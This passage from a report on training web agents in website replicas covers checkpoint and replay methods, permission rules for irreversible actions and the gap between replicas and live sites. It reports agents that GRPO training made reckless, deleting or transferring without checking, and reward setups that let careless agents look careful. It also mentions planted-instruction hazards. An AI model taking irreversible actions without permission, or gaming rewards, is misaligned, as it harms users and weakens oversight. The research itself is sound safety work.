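GRPO makes the shortage worse because it learns by comparing attempts at the same task. With eight attempts per group, about 85% of groups contain no visit to the confirmation box, 14% contain one, and 1% contain two or more. Comparing an attempt that clicked "Delete" with one that clicked "Cancel" requires at least two visits. If all eight attempts start at the confirmation box, every group has enough visits for this comparison.

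A trainer can start the agent just before a risky action by writing the situation into the seed state, replaying recorded actions, or restoring a checkpoint, which is a saved state of a running environment from which several attempts can continue.

### Writing the situation into the seed state

*CUA-Gym* gives each task its own starting state, so the same email application can open with an empty inbox, with unanswered messages about a project deadline, or with a large backlog. In the same way, a trainer could give the GitLab user two repositories with nearly identical names, only one of which the agent should delete, and open the browser at the settings page.

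Seeding lets a trainer add hazards to tasks that had none, because it doesn't require a recording of anyone reaching the dangerous situation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a whole desktop. It changes only the starting state of a working task, leaving the instruction and the success check alone. The added hazards are deceptive pop-ups, planted instructions, phishing pages, exposed passwords and notes with malicious content. The agent must still be able to finish the task without triggering the hazard.

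A program checks for the hazard after every step, because the final state may not show whether it was triggered. For example, an agent might delete a repository, notice the mistake and create it again. The reward is the task score multiplied by a safety score, which is 1 if the agent never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did. An agent therefore gets no reward for finishing the task unsafely or for avoiding the hazard by doing nothing.

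Seeding can bring the agent close to the last click but usually not all the way. GitLab's database has no record of an open confirmation box or a half-typed name, because these exist only in the browser's memory. Seeding can recreate a half-filled form only if the site saves drafts. The agent also starts with an empty history, so the trainer has to write one or choose an instruction that makes sense starting from the settings page.

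### Replaying the recorded actions

With action replay, the trainer resets the server and repeats the clicks and keystrokes that led to the wanted screen. This recreates the confirmation box and the typed name, because the page's own scripts run again. But replay takes longer the later the screen comes in the task, and it can fail if, for example, a menu loads late and the next click lands on something else.

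*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to return to an earlier page during a task, so that an agent can try alternatives, though it doesn't train the agent. The software opens a second browser tab and goes to the nearest earlier address that shows the same content after a refresh. It then repeats only the actions needed from there, such as scrolling or filling in a field.

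Before each action, the software compares the page with its record of the first visit. The element that the action uses must still exist, with the same role, label and value, and the elements around it must match too. If anything differs, the software abandons the replay and the agent's main tab stays as it was. If everything matches, the agent continues from the rebuilt page.

The second tab protects the page but not the server's data, so once the agent changes stored data, the software abandons all earlier pages and treats the current one as a new starting point. To anticipate such changes, it flags most button clicks and any press of Enter as possibly destructive, and treats links as safe. After the action, it checks the browser's requests and counts any POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE as a change. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive.

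Adding checked replay raised the success rate on 155 WebArena tasks only slightly, from 58.7% to 60.0%, or two more tasks. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that on very dynamic sites the comparison may fail every time, so the agent can only move forward.

A trainer who owns the server can go further than WebOperator by resetting the replica before the replay. The reset undoes earlier changes, so the replay can include actions that alter data. The comparison before each action is still useful because a failed replay may leave the agent on the wrong screen without producing an error.

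### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint restores the screen just before a risky action without repeating the earlier steps, provided it contains everything that screen depends on. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for software engineering agents, saves the entire file system and the agent's matching history after each turn, but not the contents of memory. To continue from a checkpoint, it boots a new virtual machine from the saved files. This suits programming, where the files hold most of the work, but rebooting a browser would lose an open confirmation box.

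CRIU, a Linux tool, can save the memory of running programs and resume them later. *Belayer* (2026) uses it to protect training runs from crashes. Between two actions, it pauses every process in the container, saves the changed files and the memory, and accepts the checkpoint only if both saves succeed. *DeltaBox* (2026) reduces the delay by saving only what has changed and doing so while the agent waits for the language model's next answer. It can also start many copies from one checkpoint.

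WebServ's containers offer a similar function. Lu and colleagues write that Incus can clone a running container, which would let a trainer save a state and return to it during training. The 1.78-second launch time they report is for starting a shop, not for cloning one in the middle of a task.

Developers who write their own applications can avoid saving raw memory. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with 28 apps inside a browser and describes its full state in JSON, a structured text format. A program can save this state, restore it or copy it to other instances within milliseconds. The method doesn't work on an unmodified GitLab, because GitLab wasn't written to keep its whole state in one place.

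The table compares the three methods for an ordinary web application. The checkpoint column assumes that the checkpoint includes memory.

| What the trainer wants | Seed state | Action replay | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and permissions | Yes | Yes, after a reset to the same seed state | Yes |
| Logged-in browser | With a matching login | With a matching login | Yes, unless the session has expired |
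| Half-filled form | Only if the site saves drafts | Yes, by typing again | Yes |
| Open confirmation box | Usually not | Yes, by clicking again | Yes |
| Agent's history | The trainer has to write it | From the recording | Saved alongside |
| A situation nobody has recorded | Yes | No | No |
| Time for each start | About that of a reset | Grows with the number of steps | Depends little on the number of steps |

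### Training from checkpoints

Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, tested checkpoints in training. Their agent, based on a model with about 4 billion parameters, practiced on MobileGym and on CUA-Gym-Hub, the web applications built for CUA-Gym. Stronger models completed the tasks first, Qwen3.8-Max on MobileGym and GPT-6 Astra on CUA-Gym-Hub. The researchers kept the attempts that succeeded and saved checkpoints along the way. The checkpoint at step *t* is

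*c*ₜ = (*x*, *h*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

where *x* is the task, *h*ₜ is the history the agent can see, *o*ₜ is the current observation, and *e*ₜ is a reference to the saved environment.

CRIU and Podman, a container program similar to Docker, save the environment between actions. CRIU stores the running processes, including the browser's memory and the page's script data, and Podman adds the files that have changed. The original container can keep running. The checkpoint is later restored into another container, and the agent is given the matching history. One checkpoint can start any number of attempts.

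Restoring a saved state closes the existing TCP connections, which browsers and servers use to exchange data, so that each copy can open its own. A page that receives live updates has to reconnect, and any reply still in transit is lost.

Before the agent continues, a program checks that the server is working and that a screenshot can be taken. Further tests compare the observation and the result of the task's success check before and after restoring. Chai and colleagues caution that these checks "do not constitute proof of complete state equivalence". Two copies may also diverge if they depend on outside services or on timing. For example, a background job may finish before the agent's next click in one copy and after it in the other.

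Restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds on MobileGym, compared with 15.7 seconds for replaying ten steps. On CUA-Gym-Hub, restoring took 3.21 seconds and replaying ten steps took 11.3 seconds. If every replayed step takes equally long, restoring is faster than replaying from two steps into a MobileGym task and from three steps into a CUA-Gym-Hub task.

The researchers don't train from every checkpoint. They sample eight actions from the agent at each one and calculate how often two of them differ:

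*D* = 1 − Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of samples and *n*ⱼ is the number that chose action *j*. If six samples click one button and two click another, *D* is 0.43; if the split is five to three, it is 0.54. They keep checkpoints above 0.45, where the agent seems unsure what to do. Keeping only checkpoints where some samples earn a reward and others don't would miss a screen where the agent tries many different things and all of them fail.

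Training then has two stages. In the first, the agent practices single decisions at the selected checkpoints and earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the stronger model's. In the second, it attempts each task four times from the beginning, and the results determine how it trains on that task:

- **No successes:** The agent keeps practicing single decisions.
- **One to three successes:** The agent starts at the last selected checkpoint and finishes the task from there, eight times. When it succeeds often enough, it moves back to the checkpoint before, and eventually to the first page. (Chai and colleagues give the required success rate as 75% in one place and 50% in another.)
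- **Four successes:** The agent makes only two attempts at a time from the beginning, and training uses them only if their outcomes differ.

The agent trained on 83 MobileGym tasks and 80 CUA-Gym-Hub tasks, then was tested on different tasks. It attempted each test task four times, always starting from the beginning. The table shows the average success rates.

| Training | MobileGym, 128 test tasks | CUA-Gym-Hub, 60 test tasks |
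|---|---|---|
| None on these applications | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Imitating the stronger models' attempts | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| GRPO from the beginning of each task | 47.7% | 45.8% |
| Both stages, with checkpoints | 50.2% | 57.9% |

The full method also needed 56% to 61% less interaction with the environments than GRPO. Its lead over GRPO on MobileGym is 13 successes in 512 attempts, which could be chance. Its lead on CUA-Gym-Hub is 29 successes in 240 attempts, which is more convincing, although 60 tasks is a small test.

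The checkpoints account for only part of the reduction in steps, since the method also makes fewer attempts at tasks the agent has already mastered. The count covers steps in training rollouts but doesn't appear to include those the stronger models took to reach the checkpoints.

### One click from deleting a repository

Based on the CUA-Gym-Hub timings, restoring the confirmation box 1,000 times in sequence would take about 0.9 hours, and replaying ten steps 1,000 times would take about 3.1 hours. Both could take longer with GitLab, which is a much larger program than the applications in the study, but either would still take a small fraction of the time needed for 50,000 full attempts. Most of the benefit therefore comes from starting in the middle of the task rather than from the choice between replay and checkpoints.

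As with any restored state, the server, the browser and the agent's history have to come from the same moment. At the confirmation box, this means matching five things:

- **The repository:** It must exist with its original contents, under the name that is in the box.
- **Permissions:** The account must still be allowed to delete it. In GitLab, ordinary contributors are not.
- **The session:** The browser's cookie must belong to a session that the server still recognizes. The page also contains a security token tied to that session, so a new login behind an old page can cause GitLab to reject the click.
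- **The open page:** The box must be open, with the name typed in and the final button ready to click.
- **The agent's history:** It must contain the user's request, any permission the user gave, and the steps that led to this screen.

A mismatch can make a reckless agent look careful. For example, if the session has expired, an agent that clicks "Delete" gets a login page and the repository survives. A check that only tests whether the repository still exists would then reward the agent. To catch this, the trainer can restore a spare copy, click the button and confirm that the repository disappears.

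### What should the agent do there?

Whether the agent should click depends on what the user asked for. Awadallah and colleagues sort the critical points in Fara-1.5's training data into eight types, based on the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Has the user permitted the irreversible action? Has the user supplied all the task details, such as travel dates? Has the user supplied the necessary personal information, such as an email address?

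| Permission | Task details | Personal details | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ask for what is missing, fill it in, then ask for permission |
| No | Yes | No | Ask for what is missing, fill it in, then ask for permission |
| No | No | Yes | Ask for what is missing, fill it in, then ask for permission |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fill in everything, then ask for permission |
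| Yes | No | No | Ask for what is missing, fill it in, then submit |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ask for what is missing, fill it in, then submit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fill in what the user has supplied, then submit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fill in everything, then submit |

The user has to give permission explicitly. "Please book me a flight" doesn't count, but adding "You have my permission to submit the purchase" does. If only personal details are missing, the listed behavior is to submit, though presumably the agent still has to ask for them when the form requires them.

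Deleting a repository rarely requires personal details, so what the agent should do usually depends on the first two questions. If the user wrote "Delete travel-notes", the agent should ask for confirmation before the last click. If the user added "You don't need to check with me", it should click without asking. If the user gave permission to delete "the old travel repository" and there are two, it should ask which one.

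A trainer could use the same saved screen for several of these cases by changing the request and adjusting the history to fit. The cases should include both requests that give full permission and requests that give none, because an agent trained on only one type would learn to click every time or stop every time.

Awadallah and colleagues apply the scheme to complete attempts, not to restored screens. A language model determines the type from the request and the screenshots, and a verifier excludes from the training data any attempt that passed a critical point without approval. Fara-1.5 has an action for asking the user a question, and it stops at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did. That result doesn't show how well the agent continues once the user has agreed.

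### Practice at succeeding is not practice at caution

The studies that trained agents from checkpoints trained them to complete tasks, not to be careful. Chai and colleagues reward the agent for matching a stronger model's action or finishing the task. Their rule for matching actions would be dangerous at the confirmation box. It treats any typed text as matching any other, so an agent that typed the wrong repository's name would earn the full reward for that step. Two clicks also match if they are within 5% of the screen's width and height of each other, so a click on "Delete" could match a click on a neighboring "Cancel" button.

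Their way of selecting checkpoints is also unsuitable for this purpose. If the agent clicks "Delete" in all eight samples, *D* is 0 and the method skips the screen, even though an agent that deletes repositories without hesitation most needs the practice. A trainer who wants to teach caution should choose starting points by how much damage the next action could do, whether or not the agent is unsure.

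Another problem is that the starting points come from other models' attempts. The weaker agent might never have reached those screens, or might have reached them after different steps and mistakes, so practicing from them may not prepare it for the risky screens it does reach.

*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving states from the agent's own attempts. The method lets the agent finish a task once, returns to the steps where the agent was least certain, and tries other actions from there. On WebShop, the agent scored 67.8%, compared with 62.1% for GRPO. Saving a state there took only 42 milliseconds, but WebShop is far simpler than GitLab. The researchers also assume that a restored state behaves like the original, and they too rewarded agents only for doing the task.

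An agent rarely reaches the risky screen on its own, but the trainer only needs to save a few of the visits when it does. If 2% of attempts reach the confirmation box, about 500 attempts will yield ten different visits. The trainer could then restore each one 100 times, which gives 1,000 starts from states the agent can reach itself, though with less variety than 1,000 separate visits would have.

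Wu and colleagues tested models on seven high-consequence MobileGym tasks, including large transfers, bulk deletions and closing an account. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.4% of them, and the researchers found that no model explicitly refused. Completing these tasks wasn't necessarily wrong, since the instructions asked for them, but an agent trained only on such tasks would never be rewarded for checking first.

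*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that more practice in dangerous situations doesn't solve this by itself, though it studied agents that use software tools rather than a browser. The requests were harmless, but in some attempts a hidden condition made it harmful to carry them out directly. The agent could find out by checking first, which slightly reduced its reward. In two of the three sets of tasks, the hidden danger was meant to occur 10% of the time. The researchers included it in 40% of training attempts and compensated by counting each dangerous attempt a quarter as much and each safe attempt 1.5 times as much.

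Ordinary GRPO made the agents more reckless. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of dangerous situations before training and 86.3% after. Skipping the check usually works and earns slightly more, so the average reward favors it.

Larger penalties didn't fix this, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight ends in disaster and the other seven earn equal rewards, the bad attempt scores −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the agents that checked still score below those that didn't. Dong and colleagues' method gives the worst attempts in each group exponentially more weight. It reduced the harm rate to zero on the same tasks, but only from 91.6% to 66.5% on another set.

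Kang and colleagues instead taught their agent caution by having it imitate recorded attempts that avoided a hazard or refused a harmful request. The agent then avoided 66.3% of attacks in a safety test. Next, they used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks only. This raised the agent's success rate on a standard set of desktop tasks from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks it avoided fell to 64.3%.

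A trainer may not need a running website to teach a single decision. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes training on the recorded beginnings of attempts, each paired with a safe next action. The training data excludes recordings in which the harm has already happened, because no next action could prevent it. A trainer could similarly use a screenshot of the confirmation box, along with the steps that led to it, to teach the agent to ask the user before clicking. The trainer needs the restored GitLab when the agent also has to practice what comes after the user's answer.

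## How far do replicas differ from the live sites they copy?

After an agent has trained on a replica of GitLab, the delete button on the live site may look different or open an extra dialog. Some differences, called the initial mismatch, were already there when the replica was finished. Others, called drift, come from changes to the live site since then.

The initial mismatch is the difference between the replica and the live site on that first day, and drift is the difference between the live site then and the live site today. An agent that moves from practice to real use faces the difference between the replica and today's site, which needn't be the sum of the other two. If a live shop redesigns a page that the replica never had, the site has drifted, but the agent is no worse prepared than before. Building the replica more carefully reduces the initial mismatch, but only later updates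 reduce drift.

### What WebArena's sites are copies of

Some replicas don't copy a particular website at all. Zhou and colleagues assembled WebArena's sites from the following programs and content.

| WebArena site | Software | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento, which many shops use but Amazon doesn't | About 90,000 products in more than 300 categories, taken from real shops |
| Forum | Postmill, an open-source program similar to Reddit | Posts from 95 Reddit communities |
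| Code hosting | GitLab itself | 300 real repositories |
| Administration panel | Magento's own panel | Sample data from Magento's official guide |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix, a program for reading websites offline | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

The shop and the forum are stand-ins for Amazon and Reddit. An agent can learn from them how a cart or a comment thread works, but not where Amazon puts its filters. The GitLab replica, by contrast, runs the real software, so an agent that has learned where to find a project's settings can look in the same place on any GitLab server with the same version.

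Zhou and colleagues selected the content of their replicas. For 80% of the repositories, they favored projects with many stars, which users give to projects they like. They took the rest from the tenth of projects with the fewest stars. On the forum, they added communities about northeastern cities so that tasks could combine the forum with the map. They call most of their sites "virtually identical to their open-web counterparts", which is fair for GitLab but generous for the forum and the shop.

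### Appearance and functions

*WebHarbor* imitates particular websites, so reviewers can compare each replica with its original. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects or faulty images, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing.

The team cites these results as a reason to add human reviewers, because the coding agents that built the sites often overlooked such defects. The numbers therefore measure what automatic construction tends to produce, not the quality of the finished sites. They also don't separate serious defects, such as a dead checkout button that makes a purchase impossible, from ones that may never matter, such as a dead button in the page footer.

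Differences in appearance matter most to agents that work from screenshots. *WebHarbor* compares several imitations of Amazon. The one from AutoWebWorld, another collection of generated sites, has a recognizable Amazon style but a different layout. CUA-Gym's has the right structure but shows generic pictures of scenery in place of product photos, so an agent can't use the images to find an item described by its appearance, such as a blue kettle with a wooden handle.

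The team also measured the size of four collections.

| Collection | Sites | Pages per site | Images per site | Lines of code per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Infinity | 13 | 8.8 | 0 | 4,734 |
| AutoWebWorld | 29 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 3,589 |
| CUA-Gym | 98 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 5,913 |
| WebHarbor | 153 | 37.3 | 1,319.9 | 6,611 |

These averages measure the size of the replicas, not how closely they resemble the live sites. A "page" is a type of address, so a product page counts once even if it can display thousands of products. The image count includes only files stored with the site, which probably explains how CUA-Gym's shop can show pictures despite an average of 0.6 images. WebHarbor's sites average far more images than CUA-Gym's but only about 12% more lines of code. They therefore look much richer, but the code comparison gives less reason to think they do much more.

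Some functions are too complicated to rebuild, so *WebHarbor* approximates interactive maps and live tickers or replaces them with static substitutes. On a live travel site, an agent can drag the map to another neighborhood and wait for new hotels to appear. If the replica's map is a picture, the agent can't practice this, and it may learn to ignore maps.

*PhoneWorld* (2026), which builds imitations of phone apps, has a more direct way to measure likeness. People grade each type of page from the real app on a four-point scale:

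- **0:** The imitation doesn't have the page.
- **1:** It shows something similar, but without a page that the agent can reach and use for the same task.
- **2:** The page is reachable and useful but lacks important content or actions.
- **3:** The page's main action works and changes the app's data as expected.

Coverage is the share of recorded visits to the real app that went to pages with at least a given grade. If, out of 100 visits, 60 went to product pages (grade 3), 30 to search results (grade 2) and 10 to a returns page (grade 0), coverage is 90% for useful pages and 60% for fully working ones. Weighting by visits keeps a rarely used page from counting as much as the checkout. A second measure is the share of recorded moves between pages that the replica supports, and a third scores each page's appearance on five features, including its layout and key elements. The same measures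 would work for websites.

Another approach is to have a language model try to tell real sites from generated ones. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this test, called the Web Turing Score. It can show whether a site looks plausible, but a convincing page may still have an "Add to Cart" button that doesn't work.

### Smaller catalogs and harder searches

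A live shop can have millions of products. *WebHarbor* instructs its coding agents to include roughly 50 to 200 main items per site, in 5 to 15 categories. With so few items, a browser agent rarely has to look through many pages of results or narrow a search that returns thousands of products.

But the builders also make some searches harder than they would be on the live site. For each task, they add at least five items that fail exactly one of the user's conditions, such as a camera that has every requested feature but costs ten dollars too much. They allow at most half of the results to meet all the conditions. They also find and change search rankings that put the right item first, which is where a good search engine on a live site is meant to put it. An agent trained on the replica may therefore learn to check details more carefully than it needs to, which is fairly harmless.

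The replica's search function simply counts how many of the user's words match an item, ignoring common words such as "the". A live shop may also correct spelling, recognize synonyms and favor popular or sponsored products. An agent can therefore learn search terms that find the right item on the replica but work less well on live sites.

### Pop-ups, consent boxes and delays

In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticize WebArena's sites as unrealistically clean because they lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays common on live pages. Their own system generates websites using four AI agents in sequence. The first plans a task, the second builds a site for it, the third improves the site and adds interruptions, and the fourth checks in a real browser that the task can be solved.

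On one generated site for wedding venues, a cookie consent banner appears one second after a page loads. At a random moment between 5 and 15 seconds after loading, a pop-up appears with an offer of a private tour with a 10% discount. The visitor can book the tour or click "No thanks". The site saves the visitor's responses to the banner and the pop-up in the browser's local storage so that neither returns. At the checking agent's second step, the pop-up covered the search bar, and the agent had to close it before continuing.

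The third stage also replaced dead links with working pages, which increased the site from 8 pages to 18, and changed how the booking form reported errors. The original form used a browser alert, a box that blocks the page until the visitor closes it. Many programs for controlling browsers can't close these boxes, so the stage replaced them with red text under the form field. This made the task solvable but removed an obstacle that an agent may still meet on a live site.

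The random delay is realistic, but it can add noise to training. Two attempts may start from identical states and diverge because the tour offer appears just before a click in one and just after it in the other. The resulting difference in reward would affect the GRPO update as if it reflected a difference in skill. A trainer could avoid this by picking a random delay for each task and using it for every attempt in a group.

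Yuan and colleagues don't report how agents' scores differ with and without the interruptions, so it's unclear how much the added realism matters. When they left out the improvement stage, they measured only how many tasks passed the final check. *StressWeb* (2026) is meant to make this kind of with-and-without comparison, adding controlled disturbances to web environments to test how reliably agents handle them.

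Trainers also remove delays on purpose. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines recorded copies of real pages with generated sites and hosts both locally. Local hosting and a setting that skips animations cut the time per action, including the wait for the next screenshot, from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds. This made training 30% to 40% faster overall, but the agent gets less practice with slow or half-loaded pages.

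Recordings preserve a site's original layout and images, so when first made they can look almost identical to the live site. But Kar and colleagues can use only sites whose recordings play back reliably, and they keep a recording only if an agent can complete its task without a network connection. This excludes sites that behave too unpredictably, which might be the ones where an agent most needs practice.

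### Access barriers and personalization

Developers have no reason to make a replica block automated visitors, so an agent trained entirely on replicas may never have seen a CAPTCHA or been refused access. When a live site blocks it, the agent might keep reloading the page instead of telling the user.

Logins are also simpler on replicas. WebArena's agents start already logged in, and when a *WebHarbor* task requires a login, the instructions include the password. A live site may also send a code to the user's phone, especially when it doesn't recognize the browser. Tests on live sites can't show how much this matters, because none of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks requires a login and only one of WebVoyager's 643 explicitly asks for one.

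Replicas personalize what each user sees to some extent. The standard setup for a WebHarbor site has four customers, each with their own past orders and saved items, and WebArena's forum user has a long history of posts. But a live shop may also arrange its home page according to the visitor's location, device and recent searches, or show two visitors different layouts to test which leads to more sales. A reset is supposed to produce the same page every time, so such variation has to come from additional seed states.

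### Do higher scores on replicas mean fewer disruptions?

If replicas were exact copies without the disruptions, agents should do somewhat better on them than on the live sites, and the better agents should still score higher. *WebHarbor* tested this with four agents on the 15 sites that WebVoyager uses. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's scores.

| Agent | Live WebVoyager | WebHarbor, same sites | Difference in points | Share of successes lost on live sites |
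|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 | 16% |

All four agents scored higher on the replicas than on the live sites, but their ranking stayed the same. The team attributes the higher scores to fewer outdated tasks and fewer access restrictions. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the numbers very well.

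The last column ranges from 6% to 25%. If disruptions were the only difference and ruined the same share *b* of the live tasks for every agent, the column would show *b* in every row, because an agent that succeeds on a share *p* of the replica's tasks would succeed on (1 − *b*)*p* of the live ones. Sites may have blocked some agents more than others, perhaps because the tests used different browsers or took place on different days. In that case, the live scores weren't measured under equal conditions either.

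The 22% of WebVoyager tasks the team found outdated don't fit the explanation either. If all of them had been impossible in this test, no agent could have scored above 78%. To score 74.1%, Orchard-4B would have had to solve 95% of the remaining tasks, yet it solved only 78.5% on the replicas. The live test may have used updated tasks, or its judge may have been more lenient.

Blocking may not explain any of the gap for Qwen3-VL-4B. Its live score of 52.6% also appears in another of the team's comparisons, which excludes attempts that ran into a CAPTCHA. If both figures come from the same test, the smaller model scored about ten points higher on the replicas even with blocked attempts excluded from its live score.

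The replicas may be easier than the live sites because they have smaller catalogs and fewer interruptions, and their builders checked that every task could be completed. The team doesn't state whether the two tests used the same tasks and judge. It told builders to reuse suitable WebVoyager tasks word for word and then add others. A fairer experiment would run identical tasks on both versions in the same week, with one judge, and compare only the tasks for which the live site worked. Any remaining gap would reflect a difference in difficulty between the two versions.

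The six matching comparisons are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because they come from only four agents. Four agents can finish in 24 orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect match about 4% of the time. Several of the scores are also close. If each agent attempted about 643 tasks once, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be roughly 2.4 to 2.8 points. The top three agents are within 3.8 points of each other on the replicas, and GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B are 3.3 points apart on the live sites. By this estimate, only two of the six pairs differ clearly on both the replicas and the live sites, and Qwen3-VL-4B is the lower-ranked agent in both pairs.

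Yuan and colleagues make a similar argument for their generated sites. They point to an independent test in which models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the same order, with Google's first. The comparison covers only three models, and the two tests used slightly different versions of the OpenAI model. These comparisons make it likely that replicas can be used to tell strong agents from weak ones, but they don't show that an agent's score on a replica predicts its score on the live site.

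### Old software and old content

The Docker images that make WebArena's resets reliable also fix the version of every program. Its GitLab replica began as the real software, so most of the difference in functions between it and an up-to-date GitLab server comes from later releases. GitLab releases a new version every month, and any release can move a menu or add a step. The forum already differed greatly from Reddit when it was built, and Reddit's later changes add to that difference.

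The content also goes out of date. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia dates from May 2023, so it was about three and a half years old in December 2026. In a task on another encyclopedia replica, the agent must find the mayor of New York City according to the city's article. The expected answer is Eric Adams, although Zohran Mamdani has held the office since January 2026. The task still works because the expected answer matches the old article, and it tests whether the agent reads the page rather than answering from memory. But an agent that trains on old pages for long enough may learn to report outdated facts as current.

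Old content does not harm tasks such as adding a product to a cart. It matters more when the agent has to judge whether information is recent, for example by comparing the dates of two news articles with today's date.

### A clock that keeps running

A reset doesn't turn back the server's clock, so a task about last month's spending may eventually have no orders to find. If the stored answer is the total for May 2023, an agent that correctly answers zero in December 2026 fails the check. An agent that instead adds up the latest month with any orders may earn the reward. Training on this task would teach the agent to misread "last month". This example is hypothetical, based on how a frozen replica works rather than on a recorded failure.

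The simplest solution is to write exact dates, such as "in May 2023", into the task. The stored answer then stays correct, but the agent gets no practice with phrases that real users often use, such as "last month".

A fixed date like *WebHarbor*'s keeps such phrases usable only if the agent's instructions contain the same date. If they contain the real date, a careful agent will again look in the wrong month.

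The trainer could also add the same number of days to every stored date at each reset, so that the customer's latest order was always from yesterday. The trainer would then have to recalculate the answers, because months differ in length and an order may move into the next month. Weekdays also shift unless the number of days is a multiple of seven. This matters in WebForge's wedding task, where the right date is May 16, 2026, because it is the only Saturday that meets the user's other conditions.

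That date has already passed, so a booking site that checked the current date would now reject it. One of AutoWebWorld's tasks involves a flight on March 17, 2028, and it will have the same problem after that day.

### TimeWarp: the same site in six versions

Drift is hard to study on live sites because the layout, the content and the right answers all change together. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) therefore introduces three websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop that uses WebShop's products), each with six interchangeable designs. Versions 1 to 5 imitate the web design of successive periods from about 2000 to 2025, and version 6 is a plain design that doesn't belong to any period. The data and the 231 tasks are the same in every version, so a change in an agent's score comes from the design or from chance.

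The designs differ in how they work and how they look. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles. In the 2024 news site, the agent has to click an icon to open the search box. The early shops show product details on separate pages, while the later ones put them in tabs on the same page. The newest shop also has pop-up advertisements.

Ishmam and Marino first tested models that they had not trained on these sites. Qwen3-VL-8B received either the page's code or a screenshot with a numbered label on each element. With the code, its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the six versions. With the labeled screenshots, it ranged from 2.6% on the oldest version to 21.4% on version 4. People succeeded on 97.1% of the tasks in every version. A redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code, which probably explains why the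 model's success rate varied much more with screenshots.

They then trained models to imitate successful attempts by GPT-5. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-4B, which reads a text outline of the page.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
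| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The second row is closest to the case where an agent trains on an old replica and then works on a newer site. Training on version 1 hardly helped on version 1 and roughly halved the success rate on version 5 compared with no training. Training on five versions helped on every version tested, including version 6, which was not used in training.

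Part of that benefit may come from having more data. Each version supplied about 126 recorded attempts, so five versions supplied five times as many. Ishmam and Marino found that this kind of training keeps improving with more examples. A comparison using equal amounts of data would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

Training on an outdated website doesn't harm every model, and for one that starts with very little ability, it is much better than no training. Llama-3.1-8B solved almost nothing before training. After training on version 1, it succeeded on 18.1% of the tasks there, 17.8% on version 4 and 7.1% on version 5.

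These results probably exaggerate the effect of drift on a replica that is only a few years old. Versions 1 and 5 are more than 20 years apart, and the model trained on version 1 did no worse on version 2 than the untrained model. Each version has only 103 test tasks, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The tested models are also small. GPT-5 completed 757 of 768 training tasks across all six versions, although it was given written plans and the desired outcomes.

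TimeWarp's old designs are reconstructions based on archived pages and written partly by coding agents. Ishmam and Marino checked that features such as mobile layouts appear in designs from about the right period, but they don't claim to match the real sites exactly. TimeWarp also changes less than real sites do, because its content stays the same.

When Ishmam and Marino trained a model on version 6 and then on version 1, its success rate on version 6 fell, so trainers who update a replica should probably keep some practice on the old version. Recorded clicks stop working after a redesign, but a plan such as "search for the product, open its page and compare the sizes" may still apply. Ishmam and Marino had people refine a plan for each training task on one version, and GPT-5 then followed the plans on all six versions without further human help.

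### Measuring drift on a real site

No published study appears to have followed one replica and its live site over time. Nearly half the live tasks in Mind2Web, an early collection, expired within two years, which shows that websites change quickly. But a task can expire because a flight has departed, even if the airline's booking form is the same. Ishmam and Marino consider repeated tests on live sites impractical, partly because meaningful changes take a long time.

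Comparing pages would be easier than testing agents, and some of the material may already exist. *WebHarbor* instructs its coding agents to save screenshots and page code from the live site, along with the time, language and screen size. Researchers could revisit the same addresses every few months with the same settings and grade the pages as *PhoneWorld* does. Comparing the replica with the first set of saved pages would measure the initial mismatch, and comparing that set with later ones would measure drift. Researchers would still need a real account for anything behind a login, and they couldn't test the final step of a purchase without buying something.

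## Does training on replicas carry over to live websites?

Agents that practice on replicas get better at finding information on live websites. Four research teams measured this and all found gains, although each comparison has a weakness. There is much less evidence for tasks that change something on the site, and none of the teams tested whether an agent that learned caution on replicas is also cautious on a live site.

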